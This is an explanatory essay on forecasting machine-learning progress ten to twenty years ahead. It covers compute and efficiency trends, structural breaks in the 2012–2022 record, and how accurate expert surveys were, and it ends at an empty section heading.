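# Forecasting machine-learning progress ten to twenty years ahead

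## What is being forecast, and in what terms?

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Since about 2012, most of its progress has come from deep learning, which trains large networks of simple artificial neurons. The chatbots and coding assistants of the 2020s are deep-learning systems that learned mainly from text. Governments, companies and research funders make plans that depend on what such systems will do years from now, which forecasters try to predict. A forecast's horizon is the number of years it looks ahead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation that makes forecasts about its own work, calls a forecast long-range if its horizon is ten years or more.

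### Inputs, efficiency, capability and milestones

People who disagree about the future of machine learning are often forecasting different things. Some forecast inputs, meaning the money, chips, electricity, data and computation that go into a system. Of these, researchers most closely follow training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) gives 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest training run known at the time. One high-end graphics card would need about 45,000 years to do that much arithmetic.

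Others forecast algorithmic efficiency, which is how little compute a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance. A method that reaches the same test score with half the compute is twice as efficient.

Capability is what the finished system can do, and a forecaster can only check it through some measure. Usually the measure is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems, or an index that pools many benchmarks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses the task time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In software engineering it rose from a few seconds in 2019 to 2.5 hours in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). (The shared word is unfortunate. A task time horizon describes how long a job is, a forecast horizon how far off a date is.)

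Some forecasts give a date, the year in which AI will pass a milestone such as matching human experts at all intellectual work. These forecasts attract the most attention and are the hardest to define precisely. In 1964, forecasters expected automation to reach "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Open Philanthropy lists this prediction among those too vague to mark right or wrong, because it is unclear whether a machine that only plays chess would count. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, compares such thresholds to a cloud on a mountainside, which is easy to see from the valley, although hikers inside it cannot tell when they entered. His own milestone is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of a civilisation, for instance by doubling the global rate of technological progress or making half of all people permanently unemployable.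 Other forecasters use different milestones, so their dates are hard to interpret without the definitions.

A forecaster can be right about inputs and wrong about capability. Suppose that someone in early 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, had predicted that the largest training runs would go on growing fivefold a year. That was correct, and over two and a half years it compounds to more than fiftyfold. The natural next step would have been to expect the best models of 2025 to be some fifty times larger than GPT-4 in training compute. Yet most of them used less than three times as much, by the estimates in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth did exceed that threshold, and it did not clearly outperform its rivals. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the inputs and outputs of AI development.)

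Each earlier GPT generation took roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, yet it did better at coding and search because developers had changed their methods. Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text, then post-train it on narrower tasks. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make post-training much more effective, above all by training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer could now reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. Someone who knew only GPT-5's training compute would therefore have expected it to be weaker than GPT-4.5.

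Inputs and results are still connected. Scaling laws, under which each tenfold increase in compute improves a model by a predictable amount, have held across six orders of magnitude of model size. But they are best at predicting loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next piece of text, and the link between loss and performance on useful tasks is less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined existing data on that link in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They found a close fit to a simple linear law in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely. Some abilities also seem to appear abruptly. For example, small language models failed at three-digit addition and larger ones did it easily, though some researchers attribute the apparent jump to tests that register a skill only once it is nearly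 perfect.

### Effective compute

Because better methods save compute, forecasters often fold inputs and efficiency into one quantity. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen base year:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since the base year

If developers use four times as much compute each year and their methods become three times as efficient, effective compute grows by a factor of 4 × 3 = 12 each year. A model built at the end of a year performs as if its developers had kept the methods from the start of the year and used twelve times as much compute.

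Both rates are close to published estimates. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* gives growth of 4 to 5 times a year between 2010 and May 2024. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated efficiency gains in *Algorithmic progress in language models* by fitting a statistical model to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval about 5 to 14 months), so efficiency grew a little under threefold a year. Extending the trend over 2014 to 2023, they calculated an efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold and multiplied it by roughly millionfold growth in training compute to get 22-billionfold growth in effective compute.

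The 22,000-fold saving comes from running a yearly rate forward, and Ho and colleagues point out that they never observed a saving that large in their data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the gain by removing key innovations and measuring how much each had contributed. Even after adding what they could find in other studies, they explained less than a hundredfold gain at small compute scales. Much of the rest seems to depend on scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses one of their comparisons, in which the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

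This matters a good deal for a long forecast, because multiplying the two growth rates assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same pace even if compute stopped growing. If some of the efficiency gain appears only in larger models, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow measured efficiency gains, and the twelvefold rate would fall by more than the compute figure alone implies.

### Why small differences in a rate become large

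On an ordinary graph, a quantity that grows twelvefold a year looks almost flat until the final year, which accounts for eleven-twelfths of its final height. Forecasters therefore plot growth on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same amount, usually ten. A tenfold increase is called an order of magnitude. Growth at a constant rate appears on this scale as a straight line, and the slope gives the growth rate.

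The same rate can also appear as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. For a quantity that grows by a factor *g* each year, the doubling time in months is 12 × log 2 / log *g*. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the growth of training compute for leading language models since 2020 as fivefold a year, a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | After 10 years | After 20 years |
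|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12 months | 0.30 | about 1,000× | about 1 million× |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 | about 59,000× | about 3.5 billion× |
| 4× | 6 months | 0.60 | about 1 million× | about 1.1 trillion× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | about 9.8 million× | about 95 trillion× |
| 12× | 3.3 months | 1.08 | about 62 billion× | about 4 × 10²¹× |

Annual doubling and annual tripling give similar results after one year, but after ten years they multiply the starting value by about 1,000 and 59,000. Real uncertainty about rates is wider than that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a central estimate of threefold a year for algorithmic efficiency in language models but adds that the studies cannot exclude anything from twofold to sixfold. Because the highest rate is three times the lowest, efficiency after a decade would be about 59,000 times higher at the highest rate than at the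 lowest.

No trend follows its line exactly, and two terms describe how it moves. Drift is the average yearly change on the logarithmic scale, and volatility is the typical yearly scatter around the drift. A quantity that grows fourfold in an average year has a drift of 0.6 orders of magnitude. If it grows 6.3-fold in a typical good year and 2.5-fold in a typical bad one, its volatility is 0.2 orders of magnitude.

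### Stating and testing a forecast

The simplest forecast is a point forecast, which gives a single number or year. A distribution spreads probability over all the outcomes the forecaster thinks possible. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes a distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord uses it to show how much a single year leaves out. The distribution peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that such AI will arrive by then. The median is 2030, meaning he thinks it as likely as not to arrive by that year. His 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

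An 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the forecaster thinks it has an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Kokotajlo therefore gives a 10% chance that the event comes before his range and a 10% chance that it comes after. Ord objects to "four years from now" as a summary because almost everyone would hear "between three and five". Forecasters' medians also differ, and some fall in the 2040s, but their distributions overlap far more than the medians suggest.

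Forecasters can give intervals for rates as well as for dates. In a personal estimate published in Epoch AI's newsletter, one researcher puts the yearly gain in efficiency, including gains from post-training and better data, at about tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Stating probabilities also lets other people score the forecasts. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, the forecaster was well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but overconfident if they gave each one 90%. Open Philanthropy found that people who made long-range forecasts in the past rarely stated their confidence.

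Forecasters test methods on the past to avoid waiting twenty years to learn whether they work. A hindcast is a forecast made with only the data available at an earlier date and then checked against what happened. Epoch AI did something close to a hindcast. It started from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in May 2020 after training it with about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and projected the training compute of the largest model in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Growth of fourfold a year gives 10²⁵ FLOP, and fivefold gives 3 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2 × 10²⁵.

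The match looks slightly better than it should, because the growth rates were estimated partly from models released after 2020. Using only data up to GPT-3's release, Epoch AI found that training compute grew by a factor of 3.2 a year among notable models in general and 6.9 a year among the largest. Extending those rates to March 2023 gives about 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 falls between these two estimates, but they already differ almost ninefold after less than three years. Over ten years, they would differ by a factor of about 2,000.

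Hindcasts also go wrong when they rely on data from before a structural break, a point where the process behind a trend changes. According to Our World in Data, training compute doubled roughly every two years from 1950 to 2010 and has doubled about every six months since. A forecaster in 2010 extrapolating from the previous sixty years would have expected a 32-fold increase over the next decade, whereas the new rate produces about a millionfold increase. Breaks can be hard to date even afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that growth in training compute for the largest models slowed around 2018, with an 80% interval of October 2016 to August 2019.

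When the trend itself is in doubt, a forecaster can turn to a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as comparable to the one in question, but it is difficult to choose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four scenarios for AI up to 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), each with a precedent. Passenger aircraft speeds rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Antibiotic discovery slowed after the 1960s, once researchers had made the easy discoveries. The computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades, as Moore's law describes. DNA sequencing sped up beyond its exponential trend when new techniques replaced old ones. The OECD regards all four paths as plausible for AI. Choosing one of these precedents as the reference class largely determines the forecast before the forecaster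 looks at any data about machine learning.

The data cover a short period. Deep learning has been the leading method only since about 2012, and training compute has grown faster since then than at any earlier time on record. This leaves one full decade to compare with a ten-year forecast, and no full twenty-year period. How useful is that decade for forecasting the next one or two?

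## What happened between 2012 and 2022, and what drove it?

In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in an annual contest to label photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. They had trained it on two consumer graphics cards. AlexNet won by a wide margin, and within a few years most computer-vision researchers had switched to deep networks. The table covers the decade from AlexNet to ChatGPT and includes Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

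| System | What was new | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (University of Toronto, 2012) | Deep networks beat hand-designed methods at labelling photographs | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| ResNet-152 (Microsoft, 2015) | Shortcuts between layers made a network of 152 layers trainable; AlexNet had eight | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| AlphaGo (DeepMind, 2016) | Beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
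| Transformer (Google, 2017) | Processes all the words of a passage at once, which suits graphics chips | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | A model with 175 billion parameters that picks up new tasks from a few written examples | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| AlphaFold 2 (DeepMind, 2020) | Predicts the shapes of many proteins about as well as laboratory measurement | 3.0 × 10²¹ |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, March 2022) | Beat a model four times its size that had used slightly more compute | 5.8 × 10²³ |
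| ChatGPT (OpenAI, November 2022) | Brought language models to the general public | not disclosed |

Chinchilla had fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than a rival model but was trained on more text. Developers had been building models too large for their data, and DeepMind found that the number of parameters and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion.

Training compute is a poor guide to which of these systems mattered most. The first transformer used less than an image classifier from 2014, and AlphaFold 2 used about a hundredth as much as GPT-3. Much of ChatGPT's usefulness came from a method in which people rank a model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. OpenAI had published it in January 2022 with a model called InstructGPT. Epoch AI estimates that this extra training raised GPT-3's total compute only from 3.1 to 3.2 ×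 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs did grow, however, and Google's April 2022 language model, PaLM, used 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five million times as much as AlexNet.

### The break around 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) compiles training-compute estimates for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952. It finds the same break as Our World in Data, with a slightly faster early rate. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months from then to 2022, so growth rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.6 orders of magnitude a year.

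Over ten years, training compute doubles 6 times at the earlier rate, for 64-fold growth, and 20 times at the later rate, for about a millionfold. A forecast made in 2012 by extending the earlier rate would have been too low by a factor of about 16,000 (2¹⁴). Starting from AlexNet, 64-fold growth gives about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for 2022, but Google had already trained a translation model with nearly twice that in September 2014.

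Neither rate is precise. Sevilla and colleagues had only 19 systems from before 2010, and their interval for the doubling time in that period runs from 17 to 29 months. For ordinary-sized models after 2010 it runs from about 4 to 9 months, which implies anywhere from ten-thousandfold to more than a hundred-millionfold growth over a decade. This uncertainty is too small to explain the break between the two periods, because even the slowest of the later rates produces nearly 80 times as much growth in a decade as the fastest of the earlier ones.

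When AlexNet appeared, a forecaster would have had perhaps two years of data on the new trend, compared with almost sixty on the old one. Sevilla and colleagues found no visible jump between the two trends, and their results are nearly the same whether they start the new era in 2010 or 2012.

They also describe a third era, which began in late 2015 with AlphaGo, when large companies started to train some models with 10 to 100 times the usual compute. The compute behind these large models then doubled about every 10 months. That trend rests on 16 models, which the researchers at first selected by judgement. Previous analyses, which used fewer models and a single trend line, had disagreed widely. Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI found a doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Lyzhov found one of more than two years between 2018 and 2020, because he estimated that GPT-3 used only 1.5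 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017. In Epoch AI's list of models, that ratio is now nearly 480, so estimates of past compute are still being revised.

### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Chips did not start improving faster when the trend changed. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the computation that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At that rate, a fixed budget buys twice as much every 20 months or so, which is the rate Sevilla and colleagues found for the years before 2010. The early trend therefore required no growth in spending on the largest runs.

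The same improvement in chips gives about 58-fold growth over ten years. A millionfold increase therefore required another factor of about 17,000, most of which came from higher spending. The slides *AI accelerating AI progress*, which credit Epoch AI, divide a fourfold yearly increase in training compute into about 1.3-fold from cheaper computation and 3-fold from higher spending. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of individual runs from hardware, energy and staff, and finds that the most compute-intensive runs had become 2.4 times as expensive each year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). Over ten years, 2.4-fold yearly growth compounds to about 6,300-fold and 3-fold growth to about 59,000-fold, a range that includes the required factor of 17,000.

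The forecaster who missed by a factor of 16,000 could have been right about chips, but wrongly assumed that nobody would pay for much larger training runs.

Money buys more chips, and it also pays to keep them running for longer. Epoch AI separated these for the largest models from 2018 on:

| Part of the growth | Increase per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69× | about 40% |
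| Longer runs | 1.53× | about a third |
| Faster chips | 1.41× | just over a quarter |

The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the parts multiply. The product of the parts is about 3.6, less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack data for some parts. More chips and longer runs together increased chip-hours about 2.6-fold each year (1.69 × 1.53). That fits the rise in costs that Cottier and colleagues estimated, but the two results are not fully independent because most of that team were also Epoch AI researchers.

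AlexNet needed two graphics chips for training. Google used 800 for one system in 2016, and Meta used 16,384 of a much faster kind for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, according to Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*.

Developers used the extra compute to train larger models on more data. A language model's training compute, in FLOP, is roughly 6 × parameters × pieces of training text, where each piece is a word or part of a word. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies about 300 billion pieces of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training datasets at 2.5-fold a year. If compute grows fivefold a year, the formula implies that models can double in size each year.

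### How much did better algorithms add?

Developers also learned to get the same result with less compute. The size of this yearly reduction is the most disputed number of the decade. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over ten years, the higher rate would compound to a 6 × 10¹⁷-fold reduction, which nobody claims for the whole decade.

The simplest way to measure algorithmic progress is to retrain old and new models and compare them. Hernandez and Brown did this for image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Erdil and Besiroglu instead fitted a statistical model to ImageNet results and found that the compute requirement halved every 9 months (95% interval 4 to 25 months, as reported in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, 2026). *The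 Price of Progress* (2025) uses the prices users pay to run models. The price of a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, or about 3-fold a year after correcting for competition and cheaper hardware.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score. They assumed that a model's score *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

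*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

*k* is how much a model gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the methods. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). With the central values of 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, that factor is about 6.

Since *k* is the denominator of an exponent, a small error in it greatly changes the estimated yearly gain. Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within a generation differ in size but share their methods. Two generations led to estimates of 4-fold and 5-fold a year, while LLaMA 3.1 led to 20-fold. They were suspicious of the last figure but had no strong reason to drop it. With the statistical error included, their range runs from no gain to 50-fold.

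The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and 60-fold a year on an average weighted by the writer's own judgement.

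| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7× |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | image classifiers | 2.5× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | language-model training, 2012–2023, from known innovations | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | language-model training, 2012–2023 | just under 3× |
| *The Price of Progress* | running models, from prices | about 3× |
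| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | combined benchmarks | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| MIRI | combined benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different years. Those for 2012 to 2023 all lie between 1.7-fold and 3-fold. The much higher figures include the period when developers were rapidly improving post-training. MIRI counts these improvements, but the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues leaves them out. Post-training can make a language model much better at mathematics without making it any better at predicting the next word of a Wikipedia article, which was one of the 2024 study's tests.

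MIRI also measures catch-up, or how little compute later developers need to match a level of performance already reached. If the first model to reach that level used far more compute than necessary, the next one will look like a great advance in method. Catch-up is therefore more useful for predicting how soon a capability will require little compute than for predicting how far the best models will advance. MIRI expects a 20-fold improvement over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

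Even the narrow range for the decade may be partly an illusion. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their small experiments to the largest training budgets of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012. Two changes, the switch to the transformer and the rebalancing of data and model size that Chinchilla introduced, made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a budget of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate a total gain of perhaps 20-fold, less than Moore's law would deliver in ten years. The improvements they tested also overlapped, giving a 7.9-fold gain when combined instead of the 21.7-fold expected from multiplying their separate gains.

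The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each piece of text. These models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to the older LSTM design, but it doesn't grow relative to an ordinary transformer, because they are always twice as efficient as one. The method stays the same throughout the series, so all of the apparent progress comes from using it at a larger scale.

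Ho and colleagues could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training text, since both reduce the compute a model needs. Epoch AI now thinks that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress might come from better data.

By nearly every estimate, compute contributed more than algorithms to the decade's progress. At 1.7- to 3-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency grew between 200-fold and 59,000-fold in ten years, while training compute grew about a millionfold. In 2024, Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in text prediction to scale and 5 to 40% to algorithms, using Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a factor over every possible order of adding the factors. For images, Erdil and Besiroglu had attributed a larger share to algorithms, 25 to 70%. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that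 training compute for the top-scoring models rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the gains from methods that developers shared or kept to themselves.

These percentages probably understate the contribution of algorithms. Nobody would have spent millions of dollars on a training run in 2020 with only the methods of 2012. The transformer made large runs worth paying for, and a calculation that credits those runs to compute leaves out this effect.

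### Which of these causes could happen again?

Moving neural networks onto graphics chips gave a one-time boost. Manufacturers had developed these chips for video games, but they also suited the arithmetic of neural networks, so researchers who switched got years of accumulated hardware progress at once. Epoch AI suggests that until about 2018 machine learning had a "compute overhang", with experiments that were small compared with the computing power available. Developers could then scale up quickly on modest clusters. Beyond about 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters and better hardware, and compute growth at the frontier slowed to around 4.2-fold a year. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation, but it fits the timing.

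Training budgets also started low, which can't happen again. If a training run cost $1,000 in 2012 and its budget tripled every year, it would cost $59 million by 2022, which a large company can easily afford, and $3.5 trillion by 2032. The first 59,000-fold increase was certainly the easiest, and how much further spending can grow depends on revenue, electricity and chip production.

Training runs will reach a limit on their length sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of leading language models has grown about 40% a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because runs started later with newer chips and methods would overtake them. If the trend continues, developers will reach that length around 2027.

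The training compute of notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from mid-2017 to May 2024, about twice as fast as that of notable models overall. The extra growth was temporary because language models had started far behind systems such as AlphaGo. Once the largest ones caught up, around 2020, their growth slowed to about 5-fold a year. Extrapolating from language models alone in 2020 would therefore have overestimated later growth in compute.

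The fall in the price of computation seems the trend most likely to continue, because it has already lasted sixty years. Algorithms may well keep improving too. Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown in efficiency gains after the transformer, and they cite similar progress in much older parts of computing. In one experiment, programmers ran 2019 solvers for a class of logic puzzles on 1999 computers. The new solvers solved about as many problems as old solvers did on new computers, so twenty years of software progress had been worth about as much as twenty years of hardware progress. But a survey of more than 100 families of algorithms found that many had not improved at all, though between 30 and 43% had improved faster than Moore's law on problems of moderate size.

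If budgets stay flat but chips keep improving 1.5-fold a year and algorithms 2- to 3-fold, effective compute would grow roughly 59,000-fold to 3.4-million-fold over another decade. That is far less than the billions-fold growth implied by the 2012–2022 rates of spending and efficiency together. Even so, the flat-budget estimate may be too high, since some of the efficiency gains appeared only because budgets were growing.

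### What changed after 2022

Compute kept growing at about the same pace. Epoch AI measured growth of 4.4-fold a year between February 2022 and May 2024, though the interval of 1.5 to 11.8 is too wide to rule out a large change in the rate. The larger change was in post-training, where developers used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length. In this method, a model tries a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. As a result, a model's performance came to depend on how much computation it used at run time as well as during training.

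AlphaGo had already combined reinforcement learning with a search through possible moves at run time, and by early 2022 researchers knew that language models solved more problems when prompted to write out their steps. But it is hard to find a forecast from that year of when these methods would matter or by how much. The debate was mostly about scale. Lohn and Musser, for example, argued in 2022 that the growth of training compute was unsustainable and that a slowdown might already have begun.

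The effect on measured capability is visible but uncertain. In their 2025 paper, Ho and colleagues found that the best models' scores rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. However, their method also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none, and the apparent acceleration began several months before the first reasoning models, so those models cannot fully explain it. They also fitted a straight line to the scores up to September 2024, just before reasoning models spread, and extended it by a year. The line slightly underpredicted the later scores, and every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

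## What did forecasters expect, and how did they do?

In August 2012, shortly before AlexNet's win, the economist Robin Hanson went to a conference on probability methods in AI, a field he had worked in until 1993. He was most impressed by a program that wrote sentences describing simple videos. Judges found 26.7% of the sentences true. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that his old field had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others he asked, who had been in the field that long, roughly agreed.

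If a field covers 10% of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 / 0.10 = 200 years, and at 5% it takes 20 / 0.05 = 400 years. Subtracting the 20 years already spent leaves 180 to 380 years. Hanson concluded that, at current rates of progress, there was probably at least a century to go, and maybe many centuries.

He kept asking experts until 2017. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists the answers, some of which appear below. (AI Impacts is a research project that studies when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do.)

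| Year | Expert | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | analogical reasoning | 5% | none |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | natural language processing | 20% | not given |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | robotic grasping | under 1% | faster |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | constraint reasoning | 10% | slower |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | language | 10% | faster in the last five years |
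| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | explanations people can understand | under 0.5% | not given |

The method assumes a constant rate, and its result is very sensitive to that assumption. Suppose a field has covered 10% of the distance and is now moving at 0.5% a year. The other 90% takes 180 years at a constant speed, but about 38 if the speed doubles every decade. For a field that has covered 5% and is moving at 0.25% a year, the same doubling cuts 380 years to about 48. The experts' choice between 5% and 10% therefore matters much less than whether they were right about acceleration. Everyone Hanson asked in 2012 reported no acceleration. The four experts who did report it all answered in 2014 or later, and three of them saw it only in the last five years or less.

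The other assumption is that experts know how far away human ability is. Cardie and Kautz judged much the same field three years apart, yet the later estimate is half the earlier one. Peter Norvig's answer is hard to express as a single percentage. He told Hanson that speech recognition and translation had gone from unusable to usable, that search engines already far surpassed people at finding relevant pages, and that deeper question answering still had far to go.

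AI Impacts later applied the same arithmetic to a larger group. In 2016 it had asked machine-learning researchers how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the way to human-level performance the area had come in that time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) divides the first number by the second, subtracts the years already worked, and counts the remaining years from 2020.

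| Respondents | Number | Median years from 2020 to human level |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the field | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 |

The medians differ more than fifteenfold, and much of the difference seems to depend on when respondents entered the field. Those with under ten years' experience in 2016 had spent most of that time in the deep-learning boom and extrapolated from it, while those with twenty years averaged the boom with the slow period before it. AI Impacts also says newer researchers may overrate recent progress. Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said their area was speeding up, so even the shorter estimates could be too long.

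### The 2016 survey and its milestones

That question was part of a much larger survey by Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues. They wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied, about one in five. The respondents gave dates for 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. They also gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the survey defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

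Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached, and half gave the chance of reaching it within fixed numbers of years, such as 10 and 20. The researchers fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The fixed-years question consistently produces later dates, although a person with a settled view would give the same curve either way. For the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 50% chance of HLMI within 34 years when the question fixed the years, and within 17 when it fixed the probabilities. The researchers don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

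The wording of the question matters even more. Some respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others were asked the same about every occupation. In 2016 the median answer was 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the second date should not be much later than the first. Grace and colleagues suggest some explanations, for example that respondents thought first about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, or took the question to be about adoption. But a gap of more than fifty years has appeared in every round, and it seems unlikely that many respondents had a firm date in mind.

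The milestones offer a better test because some of the predicted dates have passed. In 2023 the writer Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the 2016 forecasts and found the experts about right overall, with six milestones predicted too early and six too late. They had predicted that AI would write a good high-school history essay in 2023, and he credits it with doing so that year. Only one milestone fell outside their 90% intervals. They had been nearly sure that AI would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by 2023, and it had not.

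The grading involves a lot of judgement, as Alexander acknowledges. In 2023, he counted the Atari milestone (beating the best human players without game-specific knowledge) as unmet. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) lists it as met in March 2020, when DeepMind published a system called Agent57.

Grace's team asked the same survey questions again in the summer of 2022, and this time the experts did badly. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the new medians and none came later. Eight of the nine fell outside the 90% intervals. Three had happened before the survey began, including a 2019 victory over top poker players that the respondents expected in 2027. ChatGPT met five more about three months after the survey closed, when the experts had expected those to take four to ten years. The order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones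 was almost unrelated to the actual order, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

Alexander suspects that the 2022 group did so much worse than the similar 2016 group because people choose a number of years that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. For a problem that seems hard but not hopeless, both groups might say about six years. If AI then solves it in 2023, the 2016 forecast looks much better than the 2022 one, even though both groups used the same rule. Between the two surveys, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway between no change, as expected if forecasters kept to a fixed date, and six years, as expected if they kept to a fixed distance.

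His tables also show that 15 of the 32 medians in the 2016 answers fall in 2026, exactly ten years ahead. In the 2022 answers, 22 of the 32 fall exactly five or ten years ahead. Technologies don't mature at such round intervals, so the apparent accuracy of the 2016 forecasts was probably due in large part to luck.

Forecasters can be right to keep moving a date back. If they think a breakthrough is equally likely in any year, their median should stay the same number of years away until it happens. Moving the date back is a mistake when AI has clearly made progress and the median is still as many years away as before, as with the five milestones that ChatGPT was about to meet.

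### How the dates moved

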